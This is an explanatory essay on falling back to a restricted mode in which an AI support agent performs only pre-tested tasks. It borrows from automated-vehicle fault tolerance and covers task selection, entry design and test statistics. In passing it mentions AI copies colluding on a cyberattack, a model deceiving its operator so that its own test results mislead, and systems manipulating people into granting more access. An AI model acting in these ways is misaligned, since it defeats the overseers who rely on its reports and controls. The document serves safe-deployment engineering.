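# Restricting an AI system to pre-tested tasks as a fallback, and what such a list cannot cover

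## What a restricted mode is and where the idea comes from

In a restricted mode, an AI system may do only the tasks on an approved list, all of which its operator tested and accepted beforehand. The operator switches to this mode when an observation, called the trigger, suggests that the system can no longer be trusted with its full range of tasks. The trigger might be a series of wrong answers or the discovery that outsiders can manipulate the system with a certain kind of message. The system keeps doing the tested tasks while engineers look for the fault. The strategy has no settled name. Much of its vocabulary comes from automated driving, where engineers have to decide what a car with a broken part may still do, and some of it fits poorly with software that works in language.

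Each entry on the list names a task and sets out the permitted inputs, the tools the system may use, what it has authority to do with them, and any further limits. For example, "Refund an unopened item costing under £50, bought in the past 30 days, to the card used to pay for it" is closer to a full entry than "Refund an order", which is too broad. A gate, which may be a simple program or another AI model, checks whether each request falls under an entry. A request is off-list if it matches no entry, or if it matches one in name but breaks its conditions.

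Suppose a retailer has an AI support agent that answers customers and can act on their orders. It receives 10,000 requests a day, 80% of which fall under 40 tasks the retailer has tested. If the agent fails on 0.1% of those requests and 5% of the rest, unrestricted use gives 8,000 × 0.001 + 2,000 × 0.05 = 8 + 100 = 108 expected failures a day. About 93% of these come from the 20% of requests outside the tested tasks. If a gate perfectly separated the two groups, restricting the agent to the tested tasks would leave 8 expected failures a day, but 2,000 customers a day would need help from somewhere else.

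These numbers are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the fault that prompted the switch does not affect the approved tasks. If the same fault raised their failure rate to 1.35%, the 40 tasks alone would produce 108 failures a day, as many as the whole service did before.

The retailer could instead shut the agent down, which ends the agent's failures but sends all 10,000 requests elsewhere, including the 7,992 approved ones that the agent would have handled correctly. It could replace the agent's model with a weaker one that it trusts more, which keeps the service broad but probably lowers quality on every task. Or it could keep the same agent on the same tasks and have people or programs check more of its work, which takes more work as traffic grows and fails wherever the checkers miss something. A permanently narrow product, such as a program that only tracks parcels,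 also differs from a restricted mode because it has no wider mode to return to. A restricted mode, in the plain sense, temporarily limits the same model to fewer tasks. An operator can combine these approaches, for instance by running a weaker model on the approved list with staff reviewing the refunds.

### Failing safely, and failing partly

Engineers distinguish several ways a system can behave after a fault. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that many publications on automated vehicles used terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them, and that existing definitions overlapped. Their taxonomy starts from the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults $f$, the value $o(f)$ is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its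 specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides that function, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the performance still available, $p_a(f)$, with the nominal performance $p_{nom}$ expected of a fault-free system.

A system is fail-operational if $o(f) = 1$ and $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$, and its surroundings can then carry on as before. It is fail-degraded if $o(f) = 1$ but $p_a(f) < p_{nom}$, such as a combustion engine in limp-home mode, which lets a driver continue a trip at reduced speed. A fail-safe system has $o(f) = 0$, meaning it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition. A system with $o(f) = -1$ is fail-unsafe.

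A restricted mode can be fail-safe at one level of a system and fail-degraded at another. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with two electric motors, in which a fault makes motor A go limp. Motor A has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the application requires, and fail-degraded if motor B supplies less but still enough to drive safely. Similarly, when the retailer's agent stops an off-list task, that task has failed safe, while the service as a whole is fail-degraded, provided that the 2,000 off-list customers come to no serious harm by waiting.

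A second point in the taxonomy is harder to apply to AI, namely that a system is fail-safe only with respect to a particular combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues note that a single uncovered combination is enough to invalidate the label for the whole system. Twenty distinct faults yield 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, which helps explain why car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. These engineers can at least start from an inventory of parts, but a large language model has no comparable inventory, so its operator has to rely on testing what the system does.

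The phrase "graceful degradation" is also used in this area, and it can cause confusion because it has two meanings. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) distinguishes them. In engineering at large, the phrase means that a system loses as little performance as possible when some of its parts stop working. In machine learning, it means that a model loses as little performance as possible on data unlike its training data. A restricted mode fits the older engineering sense, since it keeps unfamiliar requests away from the model without making the model any better at handling them.

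### Where a vehicle may drive, and how it stops

Even in normal operation, an automated vehicle is limited to something like an approved list of conditions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the operational domain as the attributes of a vehicle's physical surroundings, such as terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic. The operational design domain (ODD) is the subset of these conditions in which engineers designed the vehicle to operate safely. According to *Setting AI in context* (2022), nobody can guarantee any level of safety for the system's behaviour outside the ODD.

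When a fault or a change in the road leaves a vehicle unable to meet the requirements of its operational design domain (ODD), a fallback has to take over. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) gives two possibilities, a degraded form of driving or a transition to a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the usual reference for levels of driving automation, describes the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

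The choice between the two has to be made early. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, treat it as a decision for the vehicle's designers, since a car that must keep driving after a fault may need different surviving hardware from a car that only needs to pull over. Their case study uses a synthetic vehicle, so it provides no evidence about real ones, but the reasoning also applies to the retailer. If 40 tasks are to keep working after a fault, somebody has to prepare for that beforehand.

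*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote human operator, who steers it through over a mobile network. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system may be unable to bring it to a proper stop because it was not designed for those surroundings. Brettin and colleagues conclude that the vehicle should drive, whether by itself or under remote control, only where a dedicated system can still bring it to a minimal risk condition.

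Stopping is not automatically safe either. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged that this fallback can be unsafe. Stolte and colleagues make the general point that a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than one is prepared to accept. Similarly, if the retailer's agent halts midway through an exchange, after cancelling the old order but before placing the new one, it has come to a stable stop but the customer has no order.

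### Colwell's shrinking domain

The closest precursor to the restricted mode is Colwell's 2018 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, which proposed changing a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) while the vehicle is running. With a fixed ODD, a damaged car can only carry on or stop. Colwell's design shrinks the ODD to what the remaining parts can handle, so the car can keep driving within those limits. Colwell, Phan and colleagues presented the concept at an IEEE symposium the same year in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*.

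The standard illustration is a sensor failure that shortens the distance at which the car can detect obstacles. This need not end the trip. In an invented example, a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs $v + v^2/10$ metres to stop from $v$ metres per second. With a detection range of 100 metres, it can safely travel at up to about 97 km/h. If the range falls to 40 metres, the limit drops to about 56 km/h, so the domain no longer includes the motorway but still includes many city streets.

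*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the design as two layers of software, one that drives the car and one that supervises it. In the second layer, health monitors track the state of the car's parts, and a manager uses their output to determine which restrictions on the operational design domain now apply. Another monitor checks whether the car is operating within specification, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre. An AI operator needs rough equivalents of these components: a trigger for the restricted mode, a list of approved tasks, a gate that blocks all other tasks, and a person or system with the authority to switch modes.

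Colwell implemented the design as a proof of concept, which shows that such a system can be built but not that it improves safety. Nolte and colleagues point out that Colwell left for future work how the driving software itself should use the monitors' results. They also think that a vehicle needs a separate, much faster fallback alongside any such restriction, because a tactical decision can take seconds and a critical error may need a faster response.

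Brettin and colleagues contrast their approach with Colwell's, and the distinction is useful outside driving. Colwell lets the normal domain be as large as the healthy vehicle can manage and reduces it after a fault. Brettin and colleagues limit the normal domain from the start to places where the fallback would work. A retailer that followed Colwell would let its agent attempt anything on an ordinary day and restrict it to the list when something went wrong. One that followed Brettin would always forbid any operation that could not be finished or undone if the agent stopped halfway. The second policy restricts normal service more, but I expect most operators would want some of it for payments. It also protects a customer whose request is already in progress when the switch happens, which the first policy does not.

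### From vehicles to general AI systems

For general AI systems, the proposal closest to this one is a forum post, *Idea: Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI Systems*, written a few weeks after GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, produced nonsense and the company took seven hours to fix the problem. The post argues that society may come to depend on AI systems for things like fraud monitoring and medication dosage, so that shutting them down could cause deaths or large financial losses. It claims that developers will not prepare adequately for a shutdown on their own, because they keep much of the profit from normal operation while everyone else bears much of the damage from a catastrophe. It concludes that regulators should make developers pay in advance for a tested fallback, much as hospitals must have backup power.

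The fallback in the post is usually a weaker model. In the main example, OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 (hypothetical at the time) are colluding to launch a cyberattack. It notifies the customers who use GPT-5 for cyberdefence and immediately routes their requests to GPT-4, with the prompts adjusted for the older model. Human security experts provide extra monitoring until engineers find and fix the problem. OpenAI had worked out and tested all these measures beforehand.

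The author had spent about 15 hours on the idea and presents it as tentative, so it is best read as a statement of the problem. Several of its open questions apply directly to a restricted mode, including how far a partial shutdown is possible and whether the weaker model would be vulnerable to the same attack as the stronger one. The second concern is more serious for a restricted mode, which usually keeps the suspect model running. If the fault is a bug in how the agent calculates postage, a list of tasks that don't involve postage is a good solution. But if the operator fears that the model has been deceiving them, good results on 40 tests are weak evidence, because the suspect model produced them. In that case, a weaker and better understood model, or a shutdown, is a better option.

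A separate argument in AI safety is for building systems that are bounded to a domain from the outset. On this view, an AI system could deliver much of the benefit people hope for without the combination of abilities that would make it catastrophic, provided that its effects stay within known limits and people can interrupt it in time. The less sure an operator is of the limits, the more confident it must be that the system can be interrupted in time. Limits on effects should be tighter outside the domain, where the operator has less control. The main difficulty is that in some fields the useful abilities and the dangerous ones are the same. For example, a system good enough to find and repair flaws in critical software can also find flaws to exploit.

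A restricted mode adopts only part of this idea. On the bounded view, safety depends on what the model, tools and filters can do together, and an operator can narrow that without retraining anything. The model behind the retailer's gate remains as capable as before. The restriction comes entirely from the gate and from the removal of any tools, so it is weaker protection than using a model that never had the ability.

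### Roads and requests

Physical conditions define a vehicle's domain, so its developers can write the ODD as statements about speed, rainfall, road type or time of day, many of which instruments can measure. When a sensor is damaged, the braking formula above gives a new speed limit. No similar formula connects a fault in a language model to the set of tasks it can still do safely, so the operator has to test the entries one at a time. This difference affects almost everything that an operator might borrow from Colwell.

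Even in driving, the boundary is less clear than it sounds. *Setting AI in context* notes that the SAE definition leaves much open to interpretation, including how to argue that an ODD is complete, and cites five different proposals for what an ODD should contain. The boundary is harder to draw for a general model, because its tasks come in ordinary language. Suppose the retailer has approved the task "tell a customer where a parcel is". A customer writes: "Where's my parcel? If it won't be here by Friday, cancel it and put the money on my new card." The first question matches the approved task, but the customer also asks for a forecast, a conditional cancellation and a refund to an unfamiliar account. No instrument can detect that the conversation has left the approved domain. Detecting it requires interpreting the message, and the interpretation may be wrong.

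## Choosing the tasks and writing each entry

An operator choosing tasks for an approved list should first identify the worst plausible error in each one, which may not be obvious from the action itself. Suppose the retailer also sells food. Telling a customer whether a biscuit contains nuts moves no money and changes no records, yet a wrong answer could kill someone, so allergy advice is a bad candidate for the list. Parcel tracking involves a similar database lookup, but it is a good candidate because a wrong answer usually just wastes the customer's afternoon.

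The operator should then ask whether anyone can undo the error. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard record of what a deployed agent may do and sorts its possible actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. Drafting text for a person is fully reversible, blocking a card is partially reversible, contacting a customer is hard to reverse, and moving money is irreversible. The classes describe actions rather than their consequences, so parcel tracking and allergy advice would fall into the same class because both end in a message to a customer. A refund would count as irreversible, but the retailer can bring it closer to partially reversible by queuing it overnight and letting staff cancel it until morning.

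Being able to reverse an error helps little if nobody notices it in time, so the result should also be easy to check without relying on the agent. A program can compare a refund with the price on the order, but it can't easily judge whether a reply to a bereaved customer was tactful. If a person does the checking, the operator needs evidence that they are really doing it. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and slipping in harmless but incorrect proposals to see how many they catch. When reviewers approve everything by reflex, the draft treats the agent as working without step-by-step approval, regardless of its settings.

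The next criterion is how badly people need the task during an outage. This depends on what happens to a customer who has to wait, and whether staff or a web page could do the same job. How often a task comes up on a normal day is a poor guide. Few customers ask to cancel an order before it leaves the warehouse, but those who do can't wait a day. Many may want product recommendations, but they can manage without them. Need should rank below the three safety criteria, because under pressure an operator can persuade itself that almost every task is essential. If a task is both urgent and dangerous, the retailer should prepare extra staff or a simpler system for it.

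The last criterion is which components the task depends on. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a money-laundering screening agent at a Vietnamese bank that missed two matches against a UN sanctions list. Tuan and Sanyal trace the problem to a misconfigured romanisation rule that dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Any other task that used the same rule could have failed in the same way. Hsu and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that build many agents on one platform, where one over-broad credential template affects every agent but appears in none of their individual records. The retailer should therefore list the data sources, tools and credentials behind each entry. If engineers trace a fault to the returns database, they can remove the entries that use it. Listing components doesn't help with a fault in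 the model, because every entry depends on it.

### Low stakes and good test results

A task can qualify for the list because errors in it do little damage or because the agent rarely makes them. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one refund in 100, and each refund is capped at £50, so the expected loss is at most £0.50 per request. Suppose it also approves supplier invoices of up to £20,000 and gets one in 100,000 wrong, for an expected loss of at most £0.20 per invoice. At these error rates, invoices look safer than refunds. If a fault then raises both error rates to one in ten, the maximum expected loss is £5 per refund and £2,000 per invoice. The loss on each refund cannot exceed £50, even if the agent gets every refund wrong.

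The payment system sets the £50 ceiling, so a fault in the model does not change it. The error rate on invoices was measured on the model before anyone knew about the fault. Low stakes are therefore a more reliable reason to include a task when the model is in doubt.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on how people might lose control of advanced AI systems. They would ideally base safeguards on what a system can do and tends to do. But they find no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous, so they concentrate on limits outside the model. Their subject is harm on a national scale or worse, but the reasoning also applies to a retailer that doesn't know what is wrong with its agent.

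A task's stakes can be higher than they look, however. A thousand wrong refunds of £50 cost £50,000, so an entry needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. The payment system must enforce both limits, since the model may not follow an instruction to stay within them. Even parcel tracking could reveal a customer's home address to a violent former partner. Hsu and colleagues note that access to sensitive data can materially raise an agent's risk even if it can only read that data.

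Test results still matter, because an agent that gets half its refunds wrong creates more work than it saves, however small the sums. But the less the operator understands the fault, the more it should favor tasks where mistakes do little harm.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Once a task qualifies, the operator has to describe it precisely enough to test and enforce. Stix and colleagues divide the limits on an AI system into three parts:

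- **Deployment context** is the intended use together with the environment. An army that uses AI to transcribe archive documents has a different deployment context from one that uses it to select targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are the authorizations the system has to use its affordances. A system with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

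For each affordance, Stix and colleagues advise checking whether the task requires it and then considering every action the affordance makes possible. If the retailer's payment interface can issue refunds, grant store credit, change the receiving account and list past transactions, an operator who thinks only about refunds will overlook the other three. Permissions should then allow only what the task needs. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed people into granting more access. In a restricted mode, this is a reason to stop frontline staff from widening an entry on the agent's recommendation.

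Restricting a system to certain tasks takes more than limiting its tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents from domain-specific ones, such as an airline agent with access only to reservation tools like ticket lookup and refunds. Even for an agent this narrow, the set of tools doesn't specify how much it may refund, to whom, or on what grounds.

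For an approved list, the framework's main gap is that it doesn't define what counts as doing a task correctly. An agent could refund £40 to the wrong customer while using only the affordances and permissions it had.

### The agent operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal include rules for correct behaviour in what they call an agent operational envelope, the space within which an operator has certified an agent to work. They write it as $\langle \Pi, \Sigma, \Phi, \Gamma, \Lambda \rangle$:

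- $\Pi$, the permission boundary, is the set of actions the agent may perform.
- $\Sigma$, the domain scope, is the set of subject areas in which it may reason.
- $\Phi$ contains safety properties that must hold in every run.
- $\Gamma$ contains governance constraints, meaning the regulations that limit its decisions.
- $\Lambda$ is the autonomy level. At L0 a person approves every action, and at L1 a person approves the plan. At L2 the agent acts within set boundaries and escalates when unsure, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards.

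One example is an AI agent that works as a compliance analyst at a financial firm. The agent may flag suspicious activity, file reports and escalate cases, but it may not approve loans or execute trades. One safety property forbids it from telling a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report about them.

A record of the agent's steps complies with the envelope if every action is in $\Pi$, every state is within $\Sigma$, and every rule in $\Phi$ and $\Gamma$ holds throughout. This condition does not include the autonomy level $\Lambda$, so an agent at L0 could skip a required approval and still comply, unless the operator had also written that requirement into $\Phi$ or $\Gamma$.

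The envelope is part of a proposed trust certificate, which also contains the test scenarios, results, verdict, date and a signature tied to one version of the agent. A pass rate of at least 95% earns approval, 80% to just under 95% requires a human decision, and anything lower blocks deployment. Relying on a single pass rate is risky. With 200 scenarios, an agent could fail ten and still be approved, even if all ten failures were refunds to a stranger's card. Hsu and colleagues instead set pass-or-fail "floors", and one failed safety floor prevents the operator from issuing a profile, however good the average. Floors suit an approved list better because the operator has already decided which errors it can't accept.

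Tuan and Sanyal evaluated only part of their proposal. They compared four ways of getting a language model to write test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. The model received a short description of the agent's role and industry, a grid of user personas and scenario types, text extracts about the industry, or an ontology (a structured description of the industry's roles and rules). It wrote 1,800 scenarios, and two other models repeated the exercise, bringing the total to 5,400.

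In the first model's results, the scenarios based on the ontology covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. The text extracts covered about 45%, the short description about 41% and the persona grid 33.1%. The ontology's lead over the text extracts and the short description was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the best method therefore left more than half the requirements without a test. The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions. When run, the ontology-based scenarios exposed 40% of them, the lowest share of the four methods, although the paper reports no significant difference in fault detection.

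The simulation consisted only of writing scenarios, running some of them against deliberately faulty agents, and having a language model judge the results. The isolated environment for full simulations and the gate that would block uncertified agents are still proposed designs, and no agent in the pilot met the 95% threshold. The same model wrote and judged the first 1,800 scenarios, one researcher designed both the ontology and the checklist, and one founded the company whose platform they studied. The results provide some guidance on writing tests, but no evidence that an agent stays inside its envelope.

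### What a formal driving domain offers

Vehicle engineers can define permitted conditions more exactly. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* starts from a list of attributes, each with a set of possible values $D_i$. The operational domain is the set of all combinations:

$$OD = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$$

If the only attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether pedestrians are present, there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. A specification is a set of statements about these attributes, and the ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy every statement. Requiring a motorway without pedestrians leaves one combination. The vehicle monitors the ODD by checking whether its current sensor readings satisfy the specification.

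Part of a refund entry fits this form:

$$(\text{amount} \leq £50) \land (\text{days since delivery} \leq 30) \land (\text{destination} = \text{original card})$$

The retailer's databases contain all three values, but there is no counterpart to the wider domain from which to take a subset. Standards bodies publish lists of road, weather and traffic attributes, but there is no agreed list of attributes for everything a customer might write, so the retailer can't list all possible requests and mark the approved ones.

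An approved list should also treat attributes that an entry doesn't mention as not allowed, although this helps only with attributes that somebody has thought of. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* uses the opposite default, so a specification that doesn't mention road type allows every type of road. Under that default, a refund entry that didn't mention gift cards would allow refunds on gift cards.

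*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adapts the ODD to agents built on language models and includes institutional rules alongside physical limits. In its example, a robot may be able to move through a crowded hospital corridor but not be allowed to at certain hours. This broader version is closer to the retailer's situation, where most limits are policies. The paper does not resolve how to guarantee safety when conditions drift from those under which the operator certified the domain.

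An operator can also tighten numerical limits after a fault, as in Colwell's design. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues, proposes something similar for a car with weakened brakes, which could keep a greater distance from other road users instead of slowing down. The retailer could likewise cut its refund limit from £50 to £20, but an entry such as "handle complaints" has no number to reduce.

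### A refund entry in full

The entry below covers refunds of up to £50 on a verified order. The shorter version in the previous section required the item to be unopened, which neither the agent nor the gate can check, so this one relies on a warehouse scan instead.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Refund the price of one returned item at the customer's request |
| Inputs | Order and item numbers from the customer's signed-in account; a warehouse scan recording the item as returned unopened |
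| Conditions | Delivery within the past 30 days; payment by card; no earlier refund on the order |
| Tools | Look up this order; queue a refund for this item; send a standard confirmation |
| Limits | £50 per order; two refunds per customer per month; £5,000 per day across all customers; original card only |
| Exclusions | Gift cards, food and other sellers' goods; any mention of injury, fraud or legal action; any additional request |
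| Stop conditions | A tool error; a dispute over the amount; an excluded subject; six messages without a result; a limit reached |
| After stopping | Make no more tool calls, record what has happened and pass the case to staff |

Several of these details follow advice in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), which argues that an agent's reliability depends mainly on how engineers build the system around the model. It recommends giving every tool a fixed set of fields and rejecting any request that doesn't match. Here the agent supplies only the order and item numbers, and the order system looks up the price and card, so the agent has no field in which to enter a wrong amount.

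Another of Nowaczyk's recommendations is to attach a unique token to each payment request, so that the payment system recognises a retry and pays only once. Without a token, an agent that gets no response to a £40 refund request might send it again after the first had gone through, and the customer would receive £80. He also recommends limiting the agent's steps and time and recording the reason for every stop, so that staff who take over a case can see whether the agent stopped because of a broken tool or because the customer mentioned an injury.

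The daily limit should allow for normal business. If the retailer makes 150 such refunds a day, averaging £20, they come to £3,000. A limit of £5,000 leaves room for busy days and still caps the loss if something goes wrong. The exclusions are useful even though the agent can do nothing outside the list, because they give testers a set of near misses to try.

The retailer also has to test each entry as it will run in the restricted mode. Hsu and colleagues tie each profile to one deployment, including its model, surrounding software, tools and credentials. A change to the surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour ordinarily voids the profile. Switching to the restricted mode removes tools and adds a gate, so test results from the full service may no longer apply.

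### Too broad and too narrow

Suppose the retailer replaces this entry with "Help with refunds". Requests might involve six reasons for the refund, five payment methods, four conditions of the item, two kinds of seller, three destinations for the money, and amounts above or below £50, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 combinations. The original entry fixes everything except the reason, so it has only six. Testers can sample the 1,440 instead of trying them all, but they still need to know the right answer for each one they test. Some answers are a matter of judgement, such as how much to offer a customer whose birthday present arrived late, so two testers may disagree about whether the agent passed.

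The broad entry might cover 600 requests a day instead of 150, but it also covers a £900 refund to a new card, so it no longer qualifies as low-stakes. The retailer would have to do far more testing or accept a task it knew little about. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues reject a single profile for a whole agent-building platform because it would be too broad to constrain anything.

An entry can also be too narrow, such as "Refund £12.99 for a black phone case, returned unopened within seven days, to a Visa debit card." This is a single combination and easy to test, but it might cover one request a week. If the retailer sells 3,000 products for under £50, it would need at least 3,000 such entries to cover them all, which is more than the 1,440 combinations in the broad version. Most of the tests would repeat each other, since the colour of a phone case should make no difference to the refund.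 The list would also not cover a new product until somebody wrote and tested an entry for it.

A workable rule is to write a separate entry when a difference changes the correct outcome, the tools required or the worst plausible error. Gift cards need their own entry because the retailer has to restore a balance instead of refunding a bank card, but different phone cases can share one. This rule can fail because a model may react to differences that no retailer would consider important. Stix and colleagues describe a rare string of characters that confused GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. When a user asked what the string referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". A product whose name confused the model in this way could cause a refund to fail, even if the entry worked for everything else in the catalogue.

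## Testing whether each task is safe enough

Once the refund entry is written, testers know what a correct refund looks like, but they still have to decide how many correct refunds in a row the agent must complete before they add the entry to the list. A long series of successes makes a high failure rate unlikely, though no number of runs can prove that the agent never fails.

Suppose the agent gets a refund wrong with probability $p$. If the runs are independent, it gets $n$ in a row right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The retailer wants this probability to be no more than $\alpha$, the risk it will accept of approving an agent that fails at rate $p$ or worse. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n \leq \alpha$ gives

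$$n \geq \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence ($\alpha = 0.05$), ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. The number of runs needed is roughly $3/p$, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many. With 150 refunds a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about one wrong refund a week.

These counts apply only if no run fails. If the retailer wants to tolerate one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 1%, it needs 473 runs instead of 299, and it has to decide this before the test starts. Extending the test only after seeing a failure would give the agent a second chance to pass, which the formula doesn't account for.

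Each of the list's 40 entries has its own test, with a 5% risk of approving a task that fails 0.1% of the time. If all 40 tasks failed at that rate, about two would still pass 2,995 runs, and the chance of at least one passing would be 87%. To keep the risk of approving any such task at 5%, the retailer can divide $\alpha$ by 40, which raises the number of runs per entry from 2,995 to 6,682. This works even if the entries tend to fail together, as they might when one model performs them all. The total is 267,280 runs, about as many as the requests customers make in 33 days under the approved list. These counts are for single requests, and sequences of tasks need their own tests.

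### What the runs have to be like

The formula holds only under three conditions, all of them easy to break: the runs must be independent, they must resemble real use, and testers must judge the results correctly.

Suppose the testers write 30 refund messages and run each one 100 times. If the agent's success depends mostly on the message, they learn little from the 3,000 runs beyond how it handles those 30 messages. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) gives a standard approximation for repeated samples, in which $K$ samples with correlation $\rho$ give about as much information as $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs of one message count as about two, so the whole test is equivalent to roughly 59 independent runs. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of 5%, but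 not one of 0.1%.

The retailer should also draw its test messages at random from its records of real refund messages. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say that testers must draw cases at random from the operational profile, meaning the mix of demands the system meets in service, and that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. If 2% of customers write in Polish and the agent fails on half of those messages, its failure rate is at least 1%, yet it could pass any number of tests in English. Testers should still write awkward cases, because these reveal faults faster than ordinary ones, but they shouldn't count them towards the 2,995.

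Even a good sample of old messages cannot include a kind of request that nobody has sent yet. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that a finite dataset cannot contain every event in an open environment, and that real performance is therefore necessarily lower than test estimates. This is usually true, but a test full of hard cases can make an agent look worse than it is.

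Finally, testers have to recognise failures. If they notice only 80% of wrong refunds, the retailer needs 3,744 clean runs instead of 2,995. This correction works only if the missed failures are random, and graders may instead always miss the same kind, which is likely if the grader is another language model. In one of Mouzouni's experiments, a model judging computer programs approved 91.5% of them, although only about 65% worked when the researcher ran them. The judge could not run code and approved programs that looked right.

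Human-written answer keys can be wrong too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. For refunds, the retailer can avoid much of this trouble by checking the payment record instead of the agent's message.

A valid test result can also go out of date as customers, software and stock change. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems and classified only 14 as mainly about whether results stay valid over time. The fault that makes the retailer switch modes may also make earlier results invalid.

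### Tasks that pass by luck

An operator usually tests more tasks than it keeps, and choosing the ones with the best results makes them look safer than they are. Suppose the retailer has 100 candidate tasks, the agent fails each one 1% of the time, and each gets 100 runs. The chance of a clean record is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so about 37 tasks pass without a failure. The retailer puts these on the list and rejects the other 63, although the agent will continue to fail 1% of the time on all 100.

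The formula still gives the right answer here, because a hundred runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and the true rate is 1%. It is a mistake to treat "no failures" as a failure rate of zero, or to assume that the tasks that passed are better than the ones that did not.

Selection does work when the differences between tasks are large. If 50 of the candidates failed 0.1% of the time and 50 failed 5% of the time, then after 100 runs each, about 45 of the good tasks would pass and probably none of the bad ones. A short test can remove tasks that the agent does badly, but it can't distinguish a task that fails once in 100 runs from one that fails once in 1,000.

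The simplest remedy is to choose tasks with the short test, then retest those tasks with new messages. If the 37 lucky tasks were each given 299 new runs, only about two would pass. The retailer could instead do everything in one round, but it would have to divide $\alpha$ by the number of tasks tested, not the number kept. With 100 candidates and a limit of 0.1%, each task would need 7,598 runs.

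The same error can occur with a single task. Suppose an entry fails its 100-run test, so an engineer rewords the agent's instructions and repeats the test. If the rewording leaves the true failure rate at 1%, the entry still has about a 75% chance of passing at least one of three attempts. The retailer should therefore record failed attempts and reserve, for the final test, some messages that engineers never see.

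### Certifying answers with fewer checks

Checking nearly 3,000 runs per entry by hand is a lot of work. Mouzouni proposes a procedure for systems that answer questions that needs only 50 to 100 human checks. The operator asks the system each question several times, usually 10, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by how often they came up. A person then marks the most frequent answer to each question right or wrong. The reliability level is the number of questions whose most frequent answer was right, divided by the total number of questions plus one. If that answer is right for 93 of 99 questions, the level is 93/100, or 93%.

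The guarantee behind this number comes from conformal calibration, a statistical method for deciding, from a system's past errors, how wide a range of answers to allow for a new question. In the full version, each test question gets a score equal to the rank of its right answer: 1 if the right answer was the most frequent, 2 if it was the second most frequent, and infinity if it never appeared. Suppose the operator has 99 questions and wants the answers it keeps to include a right one at least 90% of the time. It takes the 90th smallest score, because $(99+1) \times 0.9 = 90$. If that score is 1, the top answer is enough, and if it is 2, the operator has to keep the top two.

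This works because a new question from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering of all 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the test questions and the new question could swap places without changing the probabilities, but it holds regardless of how the model works or how biased its answers are. If no scores tie, the true chance exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ test questions, which is one percentage point for 99 questions. Ranks often tie, so in practice only the lower limit is certain.

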